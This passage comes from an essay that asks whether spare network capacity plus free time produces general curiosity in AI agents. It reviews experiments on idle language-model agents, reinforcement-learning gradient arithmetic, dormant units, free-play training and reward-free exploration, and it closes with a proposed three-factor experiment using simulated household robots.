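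In a version closer to the proposal, the household robot's standing signal for damage, untidiness and approval would act as the critic. The robot would then keep the thought that rain explains the damp patch and forget an amusing link between the piano and the linen cupboard. It might still think about a wide range of things, since many things can damage a house. But a designer would have to start the loop, because a large memory doesn't combine its own contents.

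### "Do what you want" is an instruction

Developers train language models to follow instructions, and all these agents had instructions. Szeider's prompt mentioned exploration twice, so an agent that explores after reading it may be doing what it was told.

This is a serious objection to treating Szeider's runs as evidence that exploration appears unprompted. It applies less to the differences between models, which all received the same text, and to the choice of subject, since nothing in the prompt suggested ants. A person whose employer says "take the day off and enjoy yourself" still chooses how to spend it, and choosing what to learn is likewise self-direction, though of a very modest kind.

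Kozachek and Srivastava's results are more convincing because one of their prompts, "You have no assigned task", didn't invite the agent to do anything. Agents failed to read the records in only 3.1 per cent of the open-ended runs. Even if all those runs had used this prompt, agents given it would still have read the records about 90 per cent of the time. So most of the models look around without being told to. However, the program required an action on every turn, and most of the available actions involved files, so opening one was about the easiest way to comply.

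Small changes in wording also greatly changed what the agents did. When Kozachek and Srivastava rephrased the open prompts, the share of runs in which a small Llama model produced something varied from 30 to 100 per cent. In runs with the course catalogue, a Qwen model wrote that it needed an instruction 60 per cent of the time with the original wording, never with one rewording and every time with another. The kind of output each model produced stayed broadly the same. Llama still wrote filler, and when Qwen wrote anything else, which was rare, it was about the records. We can therefore describe what a given model tends to do when idle, but not say exactly how often it does it.

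### What the models had read

The models also learned from people's writing, which includes diaries, descriptions of hobbies, weekend programming projects and many stories about machines that wonder what they are. An agent that learns it is an AI with no task and an endless series of cycles can imitate those stories. Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human text.

Behaviour learned by imitation can still be real. Damerius and colleagues think young orangutans learn from their mothers what is worth handling, and we wouldn't call their interest in it fake. If curiosity means a set of useful behaviours, an agent that learned them from books can be curious.

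The objection is a much bigger problem for the proposal's explanation of where curiosity comes from. An agent that has learned from human writing that people with free time look into things would do the same whether its memory was full or empty. None of these experiments compared two agents that differed only in spare capacity, so they can't separate the effect of spare capacity from the effect of learning from human writing.

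Human text can't be the whole explanation either. Developers train their models on broadly similar text, yet all six GPT-5 and o3 runs were projects and all three Opus runs were philosophy. The later training that turns a model into an assistant probably accounts for much of this difference. Ou suspects that such training also influenced Claude's choice of the Game of Life, which is far from the most common project in programming tutorials. Ye and colleagues found that task training can reduce exploration, so later training can change how much an agent explores as well as what it does.

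### Learning that stays in the notes

The models' parameters stayed fixed during all these runs, and Amayuelas and colleagues think this is a reason not to call such agents curious. In their terms, such an agent explores at the level of *interaction*, by changing what it reads, but doesn't adapt at the level of the *model*.

They accept that a language model's predictions improve as it reads more about its situation, even with fixed parameters, and that this can count as learning from current observations. But they say the agent must also choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and must keep what it learned after the original observations are no longer in its context. Reading more text doesn't guarantee either.

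For the second requirement, they suggest testing an agent's predictions after clearing everything it has recently read but keeping its stored memory, and again after clearing that memory too. If it predicts well the first time and badly the second, it had stored what it learned. A separate test of learning itself gives one agent observations that another doesn't get, and checks whether the agent that got them improves more on new cases.

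The proposal withstands this objection better than the other two, because it allows spare capacity to take the form of notes, as it does in the household robot. Better records led Nachkov and colleagues' agent to more varied tasks, so notes clearly affected what it did next. The agent in Szeider's Gemini run came closest to completing the full cycle. It made a prediction about itself, saw that the prediction was wrong, and planned a different test. Most of the other self-chosen work was never checked. For example, the o3 agent wrote that its new algorithm would fail less often than the standard one, but it had no way to test this.

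### Whether the agents valued what they found

The proposal also requires a valuation, but a language model receives no reward while it runs. Its training may have left it with lasting preferences, which would count as a valuation if they mark some things it encounters as better than others. Szeider's agents often wrote as if they had such preferences. The agent in the Gemini run reported a "sense of accomplishment" after setting up its first principles and called its failed prediction an "exciting discovery".

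Szeider's lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026) gives a reason to discount such remarks. Szeider asked four models to submit data to a program that rejected every submission and invented a new requirement each time. None of the 80 runs succeeded. Each time an agent used a tool, it rated how unpleasant it found the situation from 1 to 7, and the ratings rose as the failures accumulated.

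In half the runs, the agent also had a tool that supposedly cleared its internal buffers and restored its equilibrium. The tool only returned a sentence saying it had worked. Agents' ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used it. In the other runs, a tool that reported that the system was running normally had little effect.

Szeider suggests that the models may have written whatever suited the latest text, or that the sentence may have changed some internal state that they then reported accurately, like a patient who feels better after a sugar pill. Either way, the ratings don't track how the task is going. Under the second explanation, the agents would have a kind of valuation, but a single sentence could shift it.

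What the agents did is better evidence of what they valued, but that evidence is mixed. The o3 run stayed with its ants for all ten cycles, as if the project mattered to it, but it gave up nothing by staying because it had no other use for the time. The rats that crossed an electrified floor, by contrast, endured shocks to explore.

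## What spare capacity does in a learning system, and how to test the proposal

The experiments on idle language models can't show what spare capacity does. We can learn part of the answer from the mathematics of training, which determines what can change a network's parameters.

Suppose three household robots have the same oversized network and an afternoon with no task. The first gets no reward. The second also gets no reward, but it learns to predict what its camera will see next. The third learns to predict this too, and gets a reward whenever its predictions improve.

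### A robot with no reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts each parameter using the *gradient*, which measures how much the expected reward would rise if that parameter went up slightly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the standard formula:

gradient of J = E[G × gradient of log π(actions)]

J is the expected total reward, G is the total reward from one attempt, and π(actions) is the probability the policy gave to that attempt's actions. The derivation starts from the probability of everything that happened, which depends on both the policy and the world. The world's part drops out because changing the network doesn't change how the world works, such as how stiff the cellar door is. In effect, training makes the actions in each attempt more likely in proportion to that attempt's total reward.

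If G is always 0, the gradient is 0 for every parameter. Suppose a single parameter sets the probability p that the robot goes to the cellar at two o'clock, and otherwise it stays by the charger. With the usual way of turning a parameter into a probability, the formula becomes

gradient = p × (1 − p) × (reward for the cellar − reward for the charger)

If the agent chooses the cellar with probability p = 0.1, and the cellar is worth 2 and the charger 0, the gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.18, so training makes the cellar more likely. If both are worth 0, the gradient is 0 and p stays at 0.1. Adding a billion parameters would not change this, because their gradients would also be 0.

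The gradient is also 0 if both are worth 5, because it depends only on the difference between them. Single attempts would still push p up or down at random, and the pushes would cancel only on average. Some methods used to train language models remove this noise by comparing each attempt's reward with the group average. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, such a method gets no gradient from reward, whatever the parameters are.

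Other parts of the training procedure can still move the network. Many developers add a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that this penalty dominated the updates on mathematics problems where all 512 of a model's attempts earned the same reward. The penalty pulls the model back toward its old behaviour, so it doesn't help a new interest develop.

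Even with a zero gradient, an untrained network may send the robot wandering around the house at random, and the robot will keep wandering without getting any better at finding things out.

This robot has no valuation, so it isn't a counterexample to the proposal. The argument does rule out the stronger idea that a large enough network would supply its own reasons to act. With the standing signal for damage, untidiness and approval, the robot would have a nonzero gradient and could use its extra parameters to learn whatever raises that signal.

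Even a robot with a valuation can end up in the same position if nothing it does triggers a reward. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model puzzles in which it had to trace the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a named tip. The network had ten branches, each ten points long. The model never solved a puzzle, so it earned no reward and did not improve. Three other, more elaborate training methods also failed, including one meant to encourage varied answers.

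Mixing in easier stars, with five branches of five points, solved the problem without any change to the training method. But the easier puzzles helped only when they required the right skill. When the extra stars had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop. When they had five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. In both cases it still failed on the large stars. Similarly, a robot that values dry walls will learn about damp only if it sometimes does something that makes a wall drier.

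### Learning without choosing

Now give the robot a model that predicts the next camera image, and train the model to reduce its errors. This adds a second objective:

prediction loss = −log(probability the model gave to what happened next)

The gradient of this loss doesn't depend on reward. Every surprising image changes the model's parameters, so the model now has a use for its spare capacity. After a month by the charger, the robot may have learned to predict how the light moves across the hall, when the neighbour's dog will bark and who is coming down the stairs. A larger network can store more of this detail.

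But the robot still has no reason to leave the hall, so it will learn a great deal there but nothing about the attic. The prediction loss trains the model, while the policy's gradient is still zero. If the two share part of a network, learning to predict may change how the robot moves as a side effect, but nothing steers it toward what it hasn't learned.

Language models already learn generally without curiosity, in one sense. They get most of their knowledge by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous range of subjects, so a model can learn about beetles and Byzantine coinage without having looked for either. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that the data in ordinary supervised training come from a fixed set the model can't influence, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's actions help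 determine what it sees next.

So pretraining produces broad knowledge, but the model doesn't direct its own learning. The breadth comes from the people who wrote and collected the text, many of whom were curious. Capacity helps, since larger models trained this way reliably do better. A defender of the proposal could reasonably claim that spare capacity leads to broad knowledge, given broad data and training to predict it. But general curiosity means seeking knowledge, and a network trained on whatever its developers supply isn't doing that.

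In a language-model agent, the same network predicts text and chooses actions, so prediction alone can lead the agent to imitate people in its training text who explore when they have nothing to do.

### A reward for learning

With a reward for improved predictions, the two activities connect. Suppose the attic earns the robot 12 units of learning progress and the charger earns 0. The reward difference in the formula is no longer zero, so training makes the attic more likely until the robot has learned it and the reward fades. (The choice of intrinsic reward matters, since a robot paid for raw prediction error may get stuck watching static.)

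| | No reward | Prediction loss added | Reward for learning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| What trains the policy | Nothing | Nothing | Learning progress |
| What fills the spare parameters | Nothing | Whatever passes the camera | Whatever the robot goes to see |
| What picks the subject | Chance and old habits | The robot's surroundings | The robot |

Spare capacity matters most for the third robot because it lets the robot keep making progress for longer, but it doesn't supply the reward that started the search.

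*Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, 2013) describes an older design that makes the same division, splitting a robot's day into Work, Play and Dream. During Work, the machine pursues its user's goals. It may use spare processing power to learn from odd events it has recorded, but it gets no time to explore. When it has no goals left and someone is there to supervise, it switches to Play and looks for novel things it can learn. When nobody is around, the designers disconnect it from the world for safety, and it Dreams, going over its stored records and perhaps inventing tasks for the next day.

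This timetable looks much like that of the household robot, which explores at two o'clock when its chores are finished. But Steunebrink and colleagues built a curiosity drive into Play, and they justify it by the machine's limited energy, time and input rather than by any surplus.

### Whether unused parts of a network are spare

It is quite hard to say which parts of a real network are spare. So far, we have avoided this problem by treating the oversized network simply as a large one with room to learn more.

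A natural place to look for spare capacity is among units that are barely active. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores each unit by dividing its average activity by the average for its layer, and calls the unit *dormant* if its score is no higher than a chosen threshold. For example, if four units have average activities of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the layer's average is 2 and their scores are 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. With a threshold of 0.1, only the last unit is dormant.

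Researchers usually treat dormant units as a warning sign, not as spare capacity that makes a network especially ready to learn. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) traces the finding to a 2023 study, which described units in reinforcement learning networks becoming inactive as training went on. This dormancy is part of a wider problem called *plasticity loss*, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. One remedy is to reset the dormant units periodically.

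Spencer thought that a faculty becomes readier to act the longer it rests. A unit in an artificial neural network can stay idle without becoming any readier. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its input is negative for every example the network receives, its gradient is also zero, so training can't revive it.

However, low activity isn't a reliable sign of damage. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that a unit's output shows how strongly it responds now, while its gradient shows whether it can still adapt. In some newer network designs, resetting units according to their activity failed to restore learning because it reset the wrong ones. A unit counts as spare in the proposal's sense only if the network doesn't need it now and can still train it.

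A larger network doesn't necessarily have more usable capacity either. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to control simulated bodies, such as a walking humanoid and a running dog. They measured *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent patterns a layer can represent. Two units that always rise and fall together add only one pattern. Growing a standard network from about 4.5 million parameters to about 109 million lowered its effective rank, and its performance got worse.

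Ma and colleagues fixed this by deleting a random share of the connections before training. The large networks then kept a higher effective rank and on some tasks earned up to 40 per cent more reward than the complete ones. Heavy deletion hurt the small networks, which needed their connections. So giving a robot a network twenty times larger than its chores require may not give it twenty times the room to learn, and may leave it with less room than a smaller network would.

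### Larger networks that explored more

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence for the proposal. Its simulated robots had to reach assigned places without demonstrations or a reward designed to guide them. Most earlier work used networks of two to five layers. Increasing the depth from four layers to as many as 64 made the robots two to five times as successful at moving objects with an arm, and more than 50 times as successful on some tasks with a humanoid body.

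The behaviour changed too. With 4 layers the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, and with 16 it walked there. With 256 it learned to vault a wall in its way. The arrangement of the parameters mattered more than their number, as 8 narrow layers did better than 4 very wide ones despite having far fewer parameters.

Deeper networks also visited more of their surroundings. To test whether that explained their success, Wang and colleagues trained three networks at once. One, the collector, acted in the world and recorded what happened. The other two, one deep and one shallow, learned only from the collector's record. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow, because the record covered too little for the extra layers to help.

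So capacity let a network make better use of a good record and, separately, helped the collector produce one. The second effect is close to what the proposal needs, and it goes against the pattern in Sorg and colleagues' corridor experiments, where agents with fewer limits benefited less from a reward for variety.

The first reason for caution is that these agents always had a destination, so they were never without a task. A humanoid that can walk will see more of a maze than one that falls over, even if it isn't curious. The second reason is that the effect depended on the learning method. Several standard methods gained nothing from more than 4 layers, and Wang and colleagues found little benefit from depth when the agents learned from fixed datasets. In Rentschler and Roberts's bandit, memory beyond what the task needed also brought no gain. Together, these results suggest that capacity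 amplifies exploration when an agent already has a reason to move around.

### Free play

In *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents*, Branwen suggests giving agents something like the robot's free afternoon during training. The only change is that all rewards are 0 for a period at the start of every episode. There is no bonus for novelty.

The free-play period is meant to help agents whose tasks penalize experimenting. Dactyl, a robot hand that learned to turn a Rubik's cube, started every episode holding the cube and received a large penalty for dropping it. Stretching and shaking its fingers might have taught it a lot about them, but it would have dropped the cube. Robot footballers have a similar problem, because a player that spends the opening seconds testing the ball falls behind. Branwen expects that a new warehouse robot given a free-play period would wriggle about for a few minutes after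 being switched on, and then know how to use its arm.

The agent can still learn from a period without reward. The gradient for actions in that period need not be zero, because the formula uses the total reward from the whole attempt. An action during free play gets credit for the rewards that come after it.

The two levers make this easy to calculate. An agent with only two pulls should stay with lever A, which pays 0.5 each time, rather than try lever B, with its 30 per cent chance of always paying 1. Now add one unpaid pull at the start. If the agent spends it on B, it knows which lever to use for the two paid pulls:

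0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3

If the agent uses the unrewarded pull on A, it learns nothing and earns 1. Using it on B is worth 0.3 more, all of it from the later rewarded pulls. Without the two rewarded pulls, both choices are worth 0 and the agent has no gradient.

Free play therefore still has consequences, though not immediate ones. The agent learns to investigate whatever has tended to matter in the rest of the episode, so its curiosity is a means to reward. Branwen presents this as an advantage, since a prediction loss can waste capacity on things that don't affect reward. For someone interested in the proposal, though, learning about those things is what general curiosity would look like. A robot trained on free play followed by laundry should learn to test its grip and look for the ironing board, but it would have no particular reason to learn about birds.

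It might still do so on its afternoon off, if the habit had become broad enough. Branwen suggests varying the length of free play, including episodes with none, so that the agent learns to recognise when nothing counts and takes bigger risks as it becomes surer of this. A robot trained this way could well treat two o'clock as the start of a very long free-play period. Its behaviour would look just as the proposal predicts, so any test has to control what an agent did in training.

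Branwen knew of no one who had tried the idea, but Stadie and colleagues tested something close to it in 2018. Their agents got several episodes in each new world, and in the exploratory ones the training procedure counted all rewards as zero. The agents could still see those rewards, which they couldn't in Branwen's version. One of the worlds was a grid whose colours and rules kept changing, so an agent had to learn which squares gave points, which killed it and which it would slide across. An agent trained in the ordinary way tended to find one square with points and stop exploring. The version with unrewarded exploration reached the best final score of the four methods tested, although its results varied most early in training.

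*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that ignoring early rewards leaves the agent with fewer rewards to learn from, and is worthwhile mainly when chasing quick rewards would keep it from finding better ones. Norman and Clune object that the amount of exploration is usually fixed in advance, although a hard task needs more than an easy one. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the same arrangement for language models, with several unrewarded attempts before a final one that counts.

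Stadie and colleagues acknowledged that this was far from real curiosity, and hoped that later work would produce agents that "truly want to explore rather than being forced to explore by mathematical trickery".

### Exploring first and getting the task later

Other researchers remove the task completely during a first stage of training, then measure how well the agent handles tasks it has never seen. This setup is closer to the proposal, which predicts that an agent will learn things it has no present use for.

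In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds divided into rooms. The agents could see only nearby squares and received no reward from the worlds. One network searched for goals that the agent would find hard, another estimated their difficulty, and the agent practised those it was expected to fail between 10 and 90 per cent of the time.

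Pappalardo then gave the agents new goals in new worlds. Within 20 episodes they reached more than twice as many goals as either agents that moved at random or agents trained with an older reward-free method. As they gathered experience of a new world, their average reward rose to as much as three times its starting level. They failed the hardest tasks, and in two of the three sets of worlds they received no reward on 60 per cent of tasks.

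What the agents had learned depended heavily on how Pappalardo defined a goal. In one version, a goal was a certain number of each kind of object in the grid. In the other, it was an exact arrangement of the grid, including the agent's position. The table shows average reward on some new tasks after 20 episodes of practice.

| New task | Random movement | Goals as object counts | Goals as exact arrangements |
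|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick something up | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cross a small empty room | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Cross a large empty room | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The differences in empty rooms may be chance, because results there varied so much between runs, but the differences for doors are much too large to be chance. Both versions chose their own goals without any task, yet only one learned to use keys, because the designer's definition made objects worth interacting with.

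In a similar experiment with language models, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B using only their reward for discoveries. Its success rate on tasks in the same text worlds rose from 23.4 to 48.7 per cent, even though they never rewarded it for completing a task. Training on the tasks themselves produced a success rate of 73.9 per cent.

They also gave each model time to explore before its task. This raised the success rate of the model trained to explore by another 3.4 points and slightly lowered that of the model trained only on tasks. The larger Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

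*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) argues that this kind of exploration is efficient because an agent does it once and every later task can draw on it. But in each of these experiments, a designer supplied a reward for reaching new places, meeting self-set goals or finding things. The experiments are good evidence that time without task reward can produce knowledge useful later. They don't show whether an agent would use such time well if it had only a large network and some unrelated likes and dislikes.

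### A test with three factors

The test below is a new design, and no one appears to have run it. It varies capacity, valuation and free time independently to separate their effects.

The setting is a simulated house with many largely unrelated subjects, such as a piano, a damp cellar, a bird feeder and a box of old coins. The agents start untrained, so they can't have learned to explore from human writing. They all do the same chores and have a prediction loss, which gives them a way to fill any spare capacity.

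The experiment needs at least two levels of *capacity*, a network that the chores nearly fill and a much larger one. Given Ma and colleagues' results, the experimenter can't assume that the larger network has more room, so they should train a copy of each network on unrelated material after it has learned the chores. The larger network has more room if its copy learns more of this material without getting worse at the chores.

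*Valuation* has three levels: none; a standing signal for damage, untidiness and approval; and that signal plus a reward for learning progress. *Free time* has two levels, with half the agents having nothing to do in the afternoon and the other half continuing their chores. There are twelve kinds of agent in total.

Experience is hard to hold equal. Every agent can have the same number of observations, but a free agent will observe different things from a busy one, and the test is meant to detect that difference. To solve this, the experimenter borrows Wang and colleagues' collectors and learners, and trains a fresh network on each agent's record after the afternoon ends. The networks are all the same size and see the same amount of data, so if one does better than another, the reason must be what the original agents went to look at.

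The experimenter then measures how quickly each fresh network learns tasks that have no connection with the chores or the standing signal, such as finding a wrong note on the piano or sorting the coins by age. Someone should fix these tasks in advance and keep them from whoever designs the signal. Large agents may collect better records even when busy, simply because they move about more skilfully, so the effect of spare capacity in free time is a difference between differences:

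effect = (large, free − small, free) − (large, busy − small, busy)

Suppose that, with the standing signal alone, large and small free agents average 60 and 35 points, while large and small busy agents average 30 and 25. The larger network adds 25 points for free agents and 5 for busy ones, so the effect is 25 − 5 = 20 points. If the free agents averaged 40 and 35 instead, the effect would be 0, because the larger network would help free agents no more than busy ones.

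Two more groups, one that moves at random and one that gets random rewards, provide baseline scores. The random rewards matter because, in Yu and colleagues' experiment, they produced most of the benefit that curiosity did in a small world.

The whole experiment should run in two versions, each with many days of training, to separate exploring for its own sake from exploring that is useful later. In the *moving* version, the agent goes to a different house every evening, where everything works differently, so nothing it learns in the afternoon can help it afterwards. In the *staying* version, it keeps the same house, so a discovery about the gutters may prevent damage the next week.

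| View | Standing signal only, moving | Standing signal only, staying | Reward for learning added | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus is enough (the proposal) | Large free agents explore widely | Large free agents explore widely | They explore widely | Large free agents with a standing signal learn no more about unrelated subjects than the random groups |
| Curiosity must be built in | No wide exploring | Errands that serve the signal, but no wide exploring | Wide exploring | Wide exploring without the added reward |
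| Curiosity appears where it pays | Exploring fades during training | Exploring grows as agents learn to use what they find | More exploring than the payoff justifies | Wide exploring that persists in the moving version without the added reward |
| The goals are the designer's | Subjects depend on the signal | Subjects depend on the signal | Subjects depend on both rewards | Agents with different signals settle on the same subjects, for reasons no designer supplied |

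The column for the moving version matters most for the proposal, because there its prediction differs from those of both rival accounts of exploring. The staying version distinguishes the two rivals from each other. Testing the view about the designer's goals also requires replacing the standing signal with a different one, perhaps for warmth and quiet, and seeing whether the agents take up different subjects. This tests whether the designer's choices shape the agent's interests, but no experiment can settle whether an interest shaped in this way belongs to the agent.

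Every row leaves some room for argument. If the large free agents stayed by their chargers, a defender of the proposal could say that the signal was too crude or the house too dull. The defender should name several suitable signals before the experiment begins and accept the result if none of them works. Someone who thinks curiosity appears where it is useful could explain a failure in the staying version by saying that the agents never learned to use their discoveries, as happened to Norman and Clune's spinning agents. A separate check can settle that by giving the agents some useful facts about the house and seeing whether they do their chores better.

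If small agents explored as widely as large ones, the proposal would still hold as a claim about what is sufficient for curiosity, but free time with a valuation would explain the result just as well without spare capacity. The experimenter could also penalize agents for using memory. *Artificial Agency Program* suggests that scarcity pushes agents toward better prediction. If agents penalized for every page of notes learned more about the house than those with pages to spare, the proposal would be wrong about the direction of capacity's effect.

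Finally, the large agents might do well on the unrelated tasks, while fresh networks trained on their records do no better than those trained on the small agents' records. In that case, the large agents would have remembered more of what they happened to see without looking for anything different, like the robot that spent a month in the hall.
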